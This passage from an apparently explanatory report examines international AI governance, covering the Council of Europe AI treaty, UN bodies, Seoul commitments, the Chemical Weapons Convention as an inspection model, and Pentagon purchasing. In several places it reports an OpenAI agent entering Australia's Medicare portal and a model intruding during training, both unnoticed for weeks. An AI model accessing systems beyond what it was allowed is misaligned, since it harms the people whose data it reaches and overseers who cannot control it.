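Chesterman argues more generally that governments have lost ground to the companies. He writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that state authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most". The essay reviews *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), in which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas sets out tools for designing international AI institutions. Maas resists the idea that AI's development is too uncertain or too inevitable to govern. Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of "we" in the book and objects that the word hides who has to act.

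Chesterman argues that a few private firms, based in a small number of countries, control the main bottlenecks in frontier AI, such as cloud computing and model development. Even a well-designed international institution can achieve little if those firms have no reason to cooperate. He thinks Maas mostly treats companies as participants in institutions that states run, and so misses the shift of power from public to private hands. Maas could reply, as Chesterman acknowledges, that his subject is the technology and not the people who build it.

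Chesterman's earlier essay, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), explains why he doubts that the companies will restrain themselves. Users have an interest in safer products but almost no leverage over the companies, which could limit what they do but have little interest in doing so if it reduces their profits. His example is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit to work without needing to make money, and later adopted a "capped-profit" structure to attract investment. The non-profit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days and a new board replaced it.

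Chesterman agrees that states still have coercive power. They can cut off chips, as the United States has done to China, and they can dismantle companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that China broke up the technology company Alibaba into six units, and that the East India Company governed much of India with its own army until 1858, when Parliament transferred its territories and soldiers to the Crown. No AI company has an army, so the United States could presumably nationalise OpenAI as Britain did the East India Company.

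With that concession, his argument is mostly about what governments are willing to do. He writes that they fear slowing innovation or falling behind their rivals, and that politicians are wary of confronting companies that own social media. *The Silicon Valley Effect*, a legal article, goes further, arguing that the largest AI companies shape the rules meant to govern them, through domestic regulation and treaties. Governments can also wait a long time to act, as Britain did when it took over from the East India Company only after the Indian Rebellion of 1857. Similarly, a state may be able to take over an AI company after a disaster without having done anything to prevent it.

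Some states also have much more coercive power over developers than others. The United States can give orders to American developers, but no leading developer is based in Australia. Australia could investigate OpenAI and question its executives, but the model that entered the Medicare portal was in another country, under the company's control. Chesterman's claim is therefore much stronger for the hundred or more governments in Australia's position than for those of the United States or China.

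Another reply is that five companies are easier to supervise than dozens, and a parliamentary committee can question two of them on the same day. Chesterman responds that government lawyers already struggle against the largest technology companies, and that companies too big to regulate are too big. Both points have some force, but the number of companies understates the work of supervising them. OpenAI alone had to review billions of runs, and it took almost two months to find an intrusion by its own model. A supervisor of five such companies would need automated monitoring or would have to rely on the companies' own.

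The companies' own pauses are harder for Chesterman to explain. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused again after a further incident during training, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's delays followed in November. These decisions cost money in a competitive market, so competition doesn't make caution impossible.

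But OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and the companies decided how long each pause would last. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, and the incident that led to the next pause came 23 days later, on 20 September. A regulator might not have foreseen that incident either, but it could have asked, before training resumed, for evidence that the new safeguards worked. Outsiders also learn nothing from voluntary pauses about a developer that decides not to pause.

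Public ownership would remove the profit motive, but it has its own dangers, most obviously secrecy. A government can classify a model and everything known about its faults, and the agency that builds the model may answer to the same ministers as the agency meant to check it. Governments also misuse technology. *Silicon Sovereigns* mentions Edward Snowden's revelations from 2013 onwards, which showed that democracies were abusing their ability to monitor people online. A state has far more money than any company to compensate victims, but that money comes from taxpayers, so the officials who took the risk might lose less than a company's shareholders would. Races between states could also be harder to stop than races between companies, because no authority above the states can make them all wait.

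Stix and colleagues expect many of their concerns about internal use to remain if governments take over the developers. A state laboratory could also run an experimental model with reduced safeguards, and the model could enter a foreign system without anyone noticing. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia what it had recorded. An intelligence agency in the same position might classify the incident and never tell Australia.

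## The Council of Europe AI convention and United Nations commitments

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature the first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Most duties in the treaty begin with the words "each Party shall" (Council of Europe, 2024). Only states and the European Union can become parties, so the treaty places no duties directly on companies.

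A framework convention sets broad principles and leaves each party a lot of room in applying them. According to the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee that studied the idea in 2020 saw three advantages in this form: it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature, make states more willing to join, and avoid rigid rules that could obstruct innovation.

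### Contractors and other companies

Article 3 divides AI activities by who carries them out. Parties must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". The treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) mentions companies working under a contract with a public authority, and public procurement. A firm that runs a ministry's benefits system is therefore covered. It is less clear whether a frontier developer acts on the ministry's behalf when it merely sells the ministry access to a general-purpose model. Stoyanova expects disputes over what "acting on behalf" means. Even on a generous reading, it is hard to argue that the developer trained the model on the ministry's behalf, because it did most of the training before the ministry became a customer.

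A weaker rule covers all other private activity, including nearly everything frontier developers do. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from these activities and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the convention's main principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". The drafters wrote that this duty doesn't necessarily require new legislation and that parties may use "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore try to meet this binding duty by agreeing on a voluntary code with its developers.

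Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart. Even a party that chooses the first option mostly has to "adopt or maintain measures", which the Explanatory Report says can include guidance and other steps without legal force. But she argues that this duty still requires states to regulate private actors, as the European Convention on Human Rights already does, and to take some steps before harm occurs.

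Such a duty is difficult to enforce after an accident. Stoyanova explains that harm alone doesn't put a state in breach of human-rights law. A breach also depends on whether the state knew or should have known about the risk, could have prevented the harm, and could reasonably have been expected to act. Governments know little about the models that companies use internally, so a government accused of failing to control one could plausibly answer that it had no way of knowing about the risk.

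Article 16 contains a testing rule like the hypothetical one in the first section. Parties must adopt measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" of AI systems before their first use and after significant modification. A party can choose "other appropriate measures" for private actors instead of applying this article to them, and if it does apply the article, it still decides when testing is appropriate. Article 16 also requires parties to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI, but a party can comply by making the assessment without banning anything.

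### What the convention leaves out

National defence is entirely outside the convention. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. According to the Explanatory Report, the security exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so it can cover a company's work for an intelligence agency. If the company sells the same model to hospitals, the convention still covers that use.

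The exclusion for research matters more for frontier developers. The convention doesn't apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that pre-trains a model on its own servers would normally be exempt. Once it releases the model, the drafters expect the system to comply "in principle", including in its design and development. This could make a developer that plans to release a model more careful during training, but it wouldn't let an authority intervene before training ends.

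Internal deployment is harder to classify. If a company gives an unreleased model to its own engineers, the model is arguably now available for use, but the company could reply that its engineers are still doing research. Neither the treaty nor the drafters' commentary on Article 3 settles the point.

The exception for risky testing could cover some of the incidents of 2026, such as when OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. Australia hasn't signed the convention, but a similar experiment in a country that is party to it could threaten people's privacy and so lose the exemption. The word "potential" means that nobody has to show that the agent actually read a medical record. But somebody has to know about the experiment, and OpenAI itself was slow to notice what its agent had done.

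### Reports and disputes

Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the parties' representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports describe what the government has done about public and private uses of AI, but they don't have to list frontier models or include test results. The conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention. If two parties disagree, they must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty provides no fines or other sanctions, and a party can leave on about three months' notice.

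Domestic oversight could be stronger. Article 26 requires each party to have an independent body with "the necessary powers, expertise and resources" to oversee compliance. In April 2024 the legal affairs committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, proposed requiring that these bodies have powers to investigate and to act on complaints, and that whistleblowers be protected (Ævarsdóttir 2024, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*). The final treaty contains neither proposal. A party could still give its oversight body the power to demand a developer's test results, but the treaty doesn't explicitly require this.

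### A loan refused in Norway

Suppose the convention is in force and Norway has joined. A private Norwegian bank uses an American company's model to screen loan applications. The model gives lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names, and the bank refuses a customer a loan for that reason.

| Who | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | The customer | Whatever Norwegian law on discrimination and data protection requires |
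| The American developer | The bank | Whatever their contract promises |
| The American developer | The customer | Possibly compensation under national law, but nothing under the convention |
| Norway | The other parties | Measures against discrimination, and an effective way for the customer to complain and contest the decision |
| The United States | The other parties | Only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, because it has signed but not ratified |

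Norway's duties are fairly broad because it has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. If it has applied them properly, the customer can take her complaint to an authority. The authority can question the bank, which is in Norway, but may struggle to find out how a company in California trained the model.

If Norway has neglected its duties, another party to the convention can raise the matter at the conference. The convention creates no international court where the customer could bring a claim. According to Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, she might instead take Norway to the European Court of Human Rights under the older human-rights convention, and that court could consult the AI treaty's Explanatory Report when deciding how far the new obligations go. Her case would be against Norway, not the developer.

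The customer could be worse off in Ukraine, which has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" for private actors. If the lender were a public agency, the whole convention would apply in either country. If the United States ratified the convention, it would have to address the risks from the developer's activities, but it could, like Ukraine, choose other measures and might point to the developer's voluntary commitments.

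### How companies came to be treated differently

According to Stoyanova, the convention's first drafts, of June 2022 and February 2023, applied directly to AI activities by both public and private actors and contained separate terms for AI providers and users. A new draft in July 2023 removed these terms and the direct regulation of private actors.

The official record doesn't show who wanted this change, because the Council of Europe keeps states' negotiating positions confidential. Drawing on interviews and press reports of leaks, Hoxtell found that the United States would accept binding rules only for government use of AI and for companies acting on a government's behalf. The Biden administration had little authority from Congress to regulate other private uses, and it didn't want a treaty to get ahead of domestic policy. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position.

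The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right for states to exempt them. The United States wanted companies left out unless a state chose to include them. Hoxtell concludes that the American model won, although the Commission secured the requirement that each party declare its choice. This slightly overstates the American victory, because each party must still do something about the risks private actors create, even if only through measures that are voluntary for the companies.

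The positions were reversed on national security, which American officials wanted the treaty to cover, partly so that countries with poor human-rights records couldn't join and then exempt their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU member states to agree, and the Americans eventually gave way.

Companies had less to argue about once private uses became optional. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the participants, but Hoxtell found that private-sector attendance at the plenary meetings dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft. American companies didn't expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them. Civil-society groups objected that most of the risks came from private companies, but they could not join the drafting group, which was open only to potential parties to the treaty. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who attended plenary meetings for the Assembly,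 wrote that the drafting group reached some compromises on scope too late for the plenary to debate them meaningfully.

In its draft opinion to the Assembly, her committee regretted that the treaty didn't cover public and private actors equally. It called the difference "a significant loophole" because private companies develop and deploy many AI systems. The committee urged the Council's member states to apply the convention fully to private actors when they ratified it, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would persuade other parties to do the same. *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, was harsher and called the choice a "get-out clause".

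In an announcement reprinted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Council of Europe defended the choice as necessary because legal systems differ. Many European governments also had reason to accept it because they expected the EU's AI Act to bind companies in their own market whatever the treaty required. They therefore gave up little by accepting a weaker treaty, which might attract countries outside Europe. Hoxtell writes that Germany, France and several others put broad participation ahead of ambitious wording.

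### Who has joined

The flexible wording attracted signatures. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories in late October 2026. The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, the four countries that had pressed for flexibility over companies. None of the four had ratified the convention. Only the European Union had, on 15 May 2026.

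The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three. Once these conditions are met, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories had ratified on the day after the October list, the convention would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

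Slow ratification doesn't prove the treaty has failed. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004, and the United States ratified it in 2006. Governments may need time to consult ministries and pass laws. But *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, suggests they may also hesitate because entry into force would start the work of the conference, which could develop shared expectations about what the treaty requires. The article uses the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law" for a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. A government that signs gets credit for supporting human rights without having to change its domestic rules immediately.

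The EU's ratification changes little for companies because, in its declaration, the EU undertook to apply the convention's obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU "through the implementation of" the AI Act, which was already in force. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) presents the Act as the EU's harmonised rules on AI. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, and the EU completed ratification at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*. The treaty might make it harder for the EU to repeal the Act without a replacement, but a party can amend its declaration at any time.

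The list of signatories looks less impressive beside Stanford HAI's count of notable models by country.

| Country | Notable models in 2025 | Signed? | Ratified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | Yes | No |
| China | 30 | No | No |
| South Korea | 5 | No | No |
| Canada | 1 | Yes | No |
| France | 1 | Through the EU | Through the EU |
| Hong Kong | 1 | No | No |
| United Kingdom | 1 | Yes | No |

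Countries that have signed, counting France, account for 53 of these 89 models, and 50 of the 53 are American. France's single model is the only one from a country bound by a ratification. US ratification would raise that number to 51, but a US president normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Even after ratifying, the United States could choose "other appropriate measures" for its developers.

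China took no part in the negotiations and can't join yet. After the convention enters into force, the Council of Europe can invite a country that didn't help draft it, but only if every party agrees.

### The United Nations: wider membership, weaker duties

The Global Digital Compact doesn't have this membership problem. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 2024, so it covers both the United States and China. However, it isn't a treaty. Hoxtell describes it as soft law, which has some moral weight but no enforcement mechanism.

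The Compact also places weaker demands on companies than on states. In paragraph 23, states made a political promise to keep their digital legislation consistent with international law. Paragraph 25 only calls on technology companies to respect human rights and assess the effects of their products, and the companies themselves made no promise to do so.

The Compact also led to two new UN bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over US objections. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

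The panel's job is to summarise existing research in a yearly report without prescribing policy. It could help governments that have few AI experts, and a warning from 40 independent scientists may be harder to dismiss than one from a rival state. But the panel can't require a developer to hand over unpublished test results or let anyone inspect an internal model, so it has to rely on estimates or on what companies volunteer.

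The UN could try to fill this gap with a binding treaty, but according to The Loop, it is unlikely to produce one. The Loop compares the problem with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have a similar weakness, although other countries could still use it to coordinate rules for models sold in their markets.

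### Promises that companies signed themselves

International organisations can also deal with companies directly. The Council of Europe (2026) has announced a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the use of AI. Such an agreement doesn't make Microsoft a party to the convention.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.AI, and others joined later. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish their plans for staying below those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

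These promises apply more directly to frontier training than the Council of Europe's convention does. They cover development, which the convention largely exempts, and they come from the companies that decide whether to train a model. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI alone made 43 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Alibaba, which made 11, didn't sign. The promises may have prompted some of the risk-management plans that companies published or updated in 2025, although Anthropic and OpenAI had written such plans before the summit.

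The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. Anthropic's weakening of its pause pledge in February 2026 arguably conflicts with its promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it can't keep within limits. Anthropic could answer that it still sets those limits and can still choose to pause. The commitments give no court or government the authority to decide whether Anthropic kept its promise.

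## The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that reaches private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids countries to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Like the Council of Europe's AI convention, it places duties on states. But inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit chemical plants about 200 times a year to check compliance, and many of those plants belong to private companies. In November 2026 the treaty had 193 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties.

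The treaty covers civilian factories because many ordinary products need chemicals that could also go into a weapon. If inspectors visited only military sites, a government could hide a weapons programme in a dye works.

### From a duty on states to a duty on companies

According to OPCW guidance, Article VII requires each party to pass laws that bar people and companies from doing what the treaty forbids, such as making chemical weapons. Each party must also name a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and other governments. Article VI, which covers lawful chemical activity, requires parties to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes, to declare certain plants and to open them to inspection.

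The United States implemented the treaty through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The Act makes it a crime for anyone to make or possess a chemical weapon, punishable by any number of years in prison, or by life imprisonment or death if the weapon kills someone. Companies must report on their use of certain chemicals. A factory owner who refuses to let inspectors in breaks American law. Officials can ask a judge for a warrant, and the Act set fines of up to $25,000 for each day of obstruction.

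To protect the government's own interests, Congress also barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country and allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Other governments could cite these exceptions to justify their own.

### Following one chemical

Thiodiglycol is used in some inks and dyes, and also to make sulfur mustard, which blisters skin and lungs. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority (NACWC), explains that the treaty sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules by their toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial usefulness. Schedule 1 chemicals have few uses outside weapons, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Thiodiglycol falls between them, in Schedule 2.

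Suppose an ink factory in Ohio used 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year. The treaty requires a declaration for any site that used more than one tonne of it in any of the past three years or expects to next year. The company reports to the US Commerce Department, and the United States must pass the declaration to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. A separate declaration covers the coming year's plans, so the OPCW learns of expected production in advance.

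The factory is also open to routine inspection because it used more than ten tonnes of thiodiglycol. If it had used eight, it would still have had to declare the chemical but would not have been open to routine inspection. The OPCW must give the government at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors can stay for up to 96 hours. They look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals and check whether any thiodiglycol is missing. If the factory began the year with two tonnes, bought 13 and ended with three, it should have used 12. If its ink accounts for only ten, the company has to explain the other two.

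How often inspectors visit a plant depends heavily on its type. The facility and inspection counts below come from the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The last column is the number of inspectable facilities divided by the number of inspections that year.

| Type of facility | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
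| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The long gaps between inspections for the last two groups are partly deliberate, because those plants handle less dangerous chemicals. The OPCW chooses which of them to inspect partly at random, so no owner can count on going 30 years without an inspection.

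The OPCW marked its 3,000th industry inspection in 2015, and its yearly totals since then bring the number to at least 4,880 by the end of 2025. Before the pandemic, it carried out 241 inspections a year. It carried out 80 in 2021 and 200 in both 2024 and 2025. It plans 210 for 2026, but its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warns that rising costs and poor security may make that impossible.

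### Missing laws, bad records and hidden weapons

The first weak point is national law. By July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported passing laws to implement the treaty, but only 130 had laws covering all the basic measures, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The 27 parties outside the 166 either had no such laws or had not reported them. These figures rely on governments' own reports. Many of the 27 may have little chemical industry, but a smuggler could look for a country with weak laws and few inspectors.

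The records have gaps too. In 2024, 102 governments declared their previous year's activities, but only 76 met the deadline. The parties' figures differed for 567 of the 807 international transfers large enough to declare. Most of these discrepancies are probably bookkeeping errors, but a diverted shipment would be hard to spot among so many. The OPCW recorded no uncertainties in that year's 200 inspections, but 11 raised issues that needed further attention. In 108, it recommended that declarations include more information. Only six inspections included taking and analysing samples.

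The worst known failures involve governments. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, but it left out a production facility, four research facilities and many munitions, which it added later under questioning. Of 26 problems the OPCW identified in Syria's declarations, 19 remained open in March 2026. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 has cooperated much more. But when inspectors arrived at a military base in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, the cylinders were gone. Officials said a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports that Syria destroyed 42 munitions in August.

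Britain now calls Russia the gravest threat to the treaty. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, it accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and backed a Ukrainian report that concluded Russia had used riot control agents. OPCW experts have confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained one such agent, CS, but their mandate there doesn't allow them to say who used it. The OPCW also couldn't investigate allegations in Sudan on its own initiative. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site in another country, but none did in 2024.

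The treaty therefore has much more power over a factory owner whose government wants to comply than over a government that doesn't. A state that treated its leading AI developer as a military asset might protect it from inspectors much as it would protect its own weapons programme.

### When a state answers for a company

Without a special treaty, international law doesn't usually treat a private company's act as an act of its state. Exceptions include cases where the state directs or controls the act, gives the company governmental powers or later adopts the act as its own. Nothing published suggests that the US government directed the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. The intrusion was therefore not legally an act of the United States, even though an American company ran the agent.

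A state can still be at fault for failing to control a company. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for the conduct of a privately owned smelter whose fumes had damaged land in Washington State. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice said that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor private operators. This modern duty is one of "due diligence", so a state that takes reasonable care can meet it even if an accident happens.

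Australia would struggle to win such a case over the Medicare portal. It would have to show serious harm, but its own deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". It would also have to show that Washington knew or should have known about the risk, even though OpenAI took weeks to notice the intrusion. Governments also disagree about whether the duty applies to computer networks, and the United States and Britain have said that state practice doesn't yet establish that it does.

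The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 deals with private companies more directly. Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for their "national activities" in space, whether a public agency or a private company carries them out. States must also authorise and continually supervise private activities. If an AI treaty copied this article, Australia would still have to show that the intrusion broke a rule of international law, but it wouldn't have to show that the United States had been careless. The United States would then have a reason of its own to require licences for risky experiments.

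Requiring authorisation doesn't guarantee control. In 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission. It later agreed to pay $900,000, but the satellites were already in orbit. Governments also agreed to Article VI before there was much of a private space industry. The Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, the United States wanted room for companies, and state responsibility was the compromise. Governments would be taking on a larger and less predictable risk if they accepted the same responsibility for today's AI developers.

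The Chemical Weapons Convention is less demanding. A party breaks it if it fails to outlaw making nerve gas or improperly refuses an inspection, but isn't automatically in breach when a criminal makes the gas in a garage.

### Inspecting AI in the same way

Several papers consider using this model for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chips report on their own use, that cloud companies keep logs tied to verified customers, and that inspectors audit major data centres. Parties could also request challenge inspections of sites they suspect of exceeding limits on computing power. The paper argues that the chemical weapons system makes it difficult for states to keep covert programmes undetected. Syria's record supports only part of this claim. The OPCW began reporting gaps in Syria's declaration in 2014, but it could settle few of them while Assad remained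 in power.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also studies the OPCW for lessons about AI. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements since the Second World War have had verification requirements, and one of them, on conventional forces in Europe, has collapsed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends preparing inspection methods now, in case fear of advanced AI later leads governments to want them.

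Inspectors can check the ink factory's accounts because a tonne of thiodiglycol can't be in two places at once. Copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched, so an inspector who finds the file where it should be can't tell from this whether it has been copied. Large training runs do need chips, which can be counted, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concentrates on them for this reason. Inspection is therefore most promising before and during training, and would do little about an open-weight model after release.

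The Convention's lists of controlled chemicals change slowly. Parties first agreed to extend them in 2019, after the Novichok poisonings in England in 2018. The amount of thiodiglycol needed to make a tonne of mustard gas stays the same, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, a developer could match today's frontier model in three years with an eighth of the training compute, and a treaty with a fixed compute threshold would miss that model.

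The convention also covers toxic chemicals that are not on its lists. Any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill or harm people, as the OPCW's director-general pointed out in March 2026 when European governments accused Russia of poisoning Alexei Navalny with a frog toxin. An AI treaty could similarly forbid harmful uses of any model, but that rule would not stop a developer from training a dangerous one.

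Chemists also have better tests than AI evaluators do. Two laboratories working separately found CS in the same samples from Ukraine, whereas two teams testing the same AI model for hacking ability could honestly reach different answers, because the result depends on the tools, time and instructions they give it.

**Industry support.** American chemical manufacturers lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. They didn't sell chemical weapons, so the ban mainly meant paperwork and inspections for them. They had more to lose if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade with countries that don't join. The industry estimated that it could lose $600 million a year in exports. A limit on frontier training, by contrast, would restrict the product AI developers sell. They might still support it if it also stopped their rivals, or if companies in countries outside the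 treaty lost access to customers or chips.

Chemical companies feared that inspectors would expose their proprietary processes. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes a confidentiality policy that tries to balance disclosing enough to show compliance against protecting sensitive information. The stakes are higher for AI because a thief who copies a model's weights has the entire model. The OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in about five months before March 2026, and an agency that stored frontier models would attract more determined attackers. Inspectors could reduce the danger by testing models on the developer's machines and taking away only the results.

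The OPCW must monitor at least 5,000 inspectable facilities in 80 countries. An AI agency could start with far fewer sites, because most leading developers are in the United States and China. This makes inspection cheaper but agreement more fragile. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force about six months before Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile, ratified it. An AI treaty would be unlikely to begin without both the United States and China, because if only one joined, it would be restricting its own developers while their strongest competitors carried on.

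Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments can't realistically stop the spread of AI, because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. They also warn that restricting AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure, and would rather governments strengthened society's defences. Their objection is strong against a treaty meant to keep capable models scarce for decades, but weaker against inspections of only the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford at any given time. Those inspections could give governments a year or two to prepare their defences before cheaper versions of the same model arrive.

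## Government purchasing and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can decide what its own staff buy and use even if it can't agree on a treaty or send inspectors into a data centre. Many rules on public-sector AI bind officials and affect a developer mainly if it wants the government's business.

### How purchasing rules affect a supplier

Officials can impose duties on suppliers through contracts. Some Pentagon contractors must report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. A similar deadline would have forced OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare access weeks earlier, but a contract could have set that deadline only if OpenAI had been a supplier.

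Officials can also test a product before they use it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon tests Anthropic's model, Claude. Before each new version goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies check its security and evaluate it by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. Few regulators can examine a frontier model so closely. But the tests start only when the developer offers a finished model, and a bad result only keeps that model off the Pentagon's systems.

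Finally, officials can refuse to buy. An agency can usually just choose another supplier. Barring a company from future contracts is harsher, and the company normally gets notice and a chance to respond first. Laws on supply-chain security let the government move faster.

The main rules for US civilian agencies are in three memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in 2025. M-25-21 covers agencies' use of AI. If a system will strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety, the agency must test it before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. M-25-22 covers purchasing and directs agencies to avoid depending on one vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. M-26-04 adds contract terms requiring language models to meet the administration's standards of truthfulness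 and ideological neutrality.

A supplier may therefore have to hand over documentation, accept limits on its use of data and help an agency with testing. None of the three memoranda requires a developer to check, before selling a model to the public, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The first two also exclude national security systems, so they don't govern the military uses at issue in Anthropic's dispute.

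### International promises on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states promise to test military AI for clearly defined uses, train the people who operate it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration isn't legally binding and places no duties on suppliers. A defence ministry that meant to keep these promises would still need test results and a way to switch systems off from its suppliers, and could demand both by contract.

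The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, have produced similar non-binding texts, which invite companies to join the discussion but place no obligations on them. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 text.

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons could eventually go further. Governments hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They have discussed banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and limiting others. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement, and they haven't yet produced a treaty. A treaty would bind states rather than companies, so it would affect suppliers through national law or by stopping their customers from buying the weapons.

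### Anthropic's contract and the two uses it refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

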